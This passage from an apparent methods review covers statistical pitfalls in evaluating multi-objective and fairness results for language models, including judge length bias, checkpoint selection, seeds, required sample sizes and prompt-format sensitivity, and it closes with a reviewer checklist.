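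A judge's preference for long answers is a particular problem when brevity is one of the objectives. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that has learned to write shorter answers without loss of quality will win only 40% of its comparisons, and a method that failed to shorten its answers will look better. The summary data that RACO used also favoured longer summaries, though some of those may well have been better. A developer can test for this bias by asking the judge to compare each answer with a padded copy of it.

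The humour classifier in the MAESTRO experiments favours brief, casual replies, while Lee and colleagues define helpfulness as giving thorough, detailed ones. The two reward models ranked only 36–38% of answer pairs in the same order. Length therefore probably explains part of the measured conflict between humour and helpfulness.

### Checkpoints, ceilings, tuning and seeds

Building a front from a run's best checkpoints can hide later declines, such as the 20-point fall in accuracy in one of Lu and Jiang's weighted-sum runs. Picking the best checkpoint also exaggerates its quality. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. The real effect is usually smaller, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and are tested on the same questions.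 Choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and scoring them on another removes the bias.

When an objective is close to its maximum, small differences in it can distort the comparison. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, most GRPO runs scored over 95% for clarity. If we measure the hypervolume of a single result from zero, raising clarity from 96% to 98% adds as much as raising accuracy from 83.0% to 84.7%. On two other models, clarity reached its maximum so quickly that the front between accuracy and clarity shrank to a single point.

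Researchers often tune their own method more than its competitors. Lu and colleagues list three learning rates, four learning-rate schedules and three strengths of the penalty on changing the weights for their gradient-based rule, but three weight vectors for the fixed-weight baseline. Lee and colleagues put more effort into tuning competing methods. They tried three learning rates for both Panacea and MO-ODPO, and compared MAESTRO with Bone Soups at three learning rates, with MAESTRO ahead each time. They still couldn't reproduce the wide front reported for MO-ODPO on a larger model. They attributed the failure to their own set-up and left MO-ODPO out of the main comparison, which seems better than ranking a failed reimplementation last.

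Leaving out strong baselines has a similar effect. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model methods with older machine-learning methods for reducing bias in predictions about income, reoffending and credit. The older methods were 48–60% better on the fairness measures and 11% more accurate. Earlier papers had reported good results for the language models without making this comparison.

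Few papers train with enough random seeds to show whether a small gain is real. Over five seeds, MAESTRO's hypervolume on summaries was 1.478 ± 0.111 and Bone Soups' was 1.470 ± 0.026. With one run of each, Bone Soups would have scored higher almost half the time. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 10.59 ± 0.22 and Bone Soups scored 9.48 ± 0.11, so one run of each would almost always have shown the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, a researcher needs about 17 runs of each method, or about five if the difference is twice as large.

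### How many questions it takes to measure a gap

The number of questions needed from each of two equally large groups is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' true accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

| True accuracies | Gap in points | Questions per group |
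|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 | 200 |
| 87.5% and 82.5% | 5 | 800 |
| 86% and 84% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 85.5% and 84.5% | 1 | 20,000 |

Detecting a 2-point gap therefore takes about 5,000 questions from each group. The earlier figure of 1,700 for auditing a 2-point limit was lower because it was based on the assumption that the test would show no gap.

The tenancy service has four native speakers for every non-native speaker. If it tests on a random sample of users, it needs about 16,100 questions, including 3,200 from non-native speakers. Even with unlimited questions from native speakers, it needs about 2,600 from non-native speakers, and with only 200 it can't reliably detect a gap below 7 points. FARO's census experiment had a similar problem, since the error on the original equalised-odds gap was larger than the gap.

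Matched questions need much less data than unmatched ones. Suppose the service writes each question in two versions. If only the first version gets a correct answer in 3% of pairs, and only the second does in 1%, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the 2-point gap in accuracy. However, the rewritten questions have to resemble what non-native speakers actually write.

With more than two groups, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst group is misleading because it tends to grow with the number of groups. If a model is 85% accurate for every group and the test has 1,000 questions per group, chance alone produces an average gap of 1.3 points between two groups and 2.9 points between the best and worst of six. With six groups, this model would usually exceed a 2-point limit.

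In an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same job, loan or medical profiles under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. They divided the spread in results across the six groups by the difference between two identical runs. They took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias, but later proved that six equally treated groups give a ratio of 2.25 by chance. The corrected method compares the spread across the six groups with the spread across six repeated runs.

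The study's final test covered 7,909 decisions by four models. The researchers also shuffled the group labels within each profile to check whether the same groups kept coming out ahead. The two checks gave different results. In two settings, the spread exceeded the noise, but no group was consistently favoured. In four hiring settings, the spread was within the noise, but names suggesting white men scored lowest by a small, consistent margin. This effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls, so reporting the spread alone would have missed it.

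### Whether fairness benchmarks agree

Using public benchmarks avoids the need to collect thousands of questions per group, but different benchmarks measure different things. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reviewed 37 of them and sorted them by whether they test associations, facts or values. One tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, and another tests whether it writes comparable reference letters for similar applicants. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found faults in many widely used datasets, including unrepresentative samples and flaws introduced by annotators.

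A model's score on a single fairness benchmark can depend on how the prompt is formatted. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that checks whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. They ran each of 22 prompt formats five times, changing only how the options were listed and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. One model's bias score for physical appearance ranged from about zero to 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. By comparison, Taraghi and colleagues measured a change in BBQ bias of only 0.06 after fine-tuning with 100 artificial tokens.

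Tang and colleagues report that format explained most of the variation in scores, with medians of 55% and 61% for the two BBQ measures and 85% and 90% for the other two. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because each analysis covered one model and one category, so the only other source of variation was randomness between repeated runs. The changes in ranking are better evidence. In the categories Tang and colleagues show, many models moved between the top and bottom of the table depending on the format. A comparison that uses one format throughout is still fair, but its conclusion may not hold for another format.

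The mix of people in a test set can also change the result. In the comparison of bias-reduction methods, Li and colleagues found that test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome improved measured fairness by 36–138%. (A gap can't shrink by more than 100%, so they presumably calculated these figures relative to the smaller gap.) For example, suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another repay a loan, and a model predicts every case correctly. The groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points on a natural sample, but are equal on a sample where half of each group repays.

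Tang and colleagues argue for measuring how models behave in conversation. They had two copies of a model discuss benchmark questions, gave one of them a demographic identity, and recorded how often each adopted the other's answer after they disagreed. Across 8 million transcripts, each model had its own pattern of treating identities differently, and that pattern was similar across benchmarks. The consistency is encouraging, but the conversations were simulated and the prompts stated the identities outright.

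Evidence that benchmarks miss unfair actions is also limited. Morla and colleagues predicted that a model could give even-handed answers and still make uneven decisions, but the models they tested didn't behave as predicted. Their agents also stated decisions without carrying them out. None of these experiments compared a benchmark score with the accuracy gap among a service's real users, so the tenancy service would still have to measure its own gap.

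### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can apply these checks to a paper or to a developer's own evaluation:

1. **Separate results.** The report lists every objective for every model before giving any combined score, and gives accuracy for each group as well as the gap.
2. **Hypervolume.** It states the reference point, the scale of each objective and the number of results per method. The ranking stays the same from a second reasonable reference point.
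3. **Fixed comparison points.** It compares methods at weights or limits chosen before testing, such as the best accuracy within 2,000 tokens, and doesn't rely on averages over a front.
4. **Checkpoint selection.** The authors chose checkpoints and settings on different questions from those used for the final scores. They also report the last checkpoint.
5. **Baselines.** Fixed weights had as many tuning runs as the new method, and the comparison uses the best fixed-weight result under any settings.
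6. **Reimplementations.** Each reimplemented method first reproduced a published result. If it didn't, the authors say so and don't rank it.
7. **Repeated runs.** The closest competitors have at least five seeds each, and the report includes every run. The authors make no claim about differences too small for that number of runs to detect.
8. **Independent scoring.** A program, people or a reward model not used in training scored the answers, and the authors tested any judge for a preference about length.
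9. **Room to improve.** The report gives the starting model's score on each objective and identifies any objective that is already close to its maximum.
10. **Group sizes.** It gives the number of people and questions in each group, a confidence interval for the gap and the smallest gap the test could detect. With more than two groups, it also gives the spread expected by chance.
11. **Fairness benchmarks.** The result holds across several prompt formats and on a test with the service's own mix of users.
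12. **Compute.** Token counts include answers that hit the length limit, with their share stated. The report also gives the cost of training, including tuning runs, and tests the compressed model if that is what users will get.
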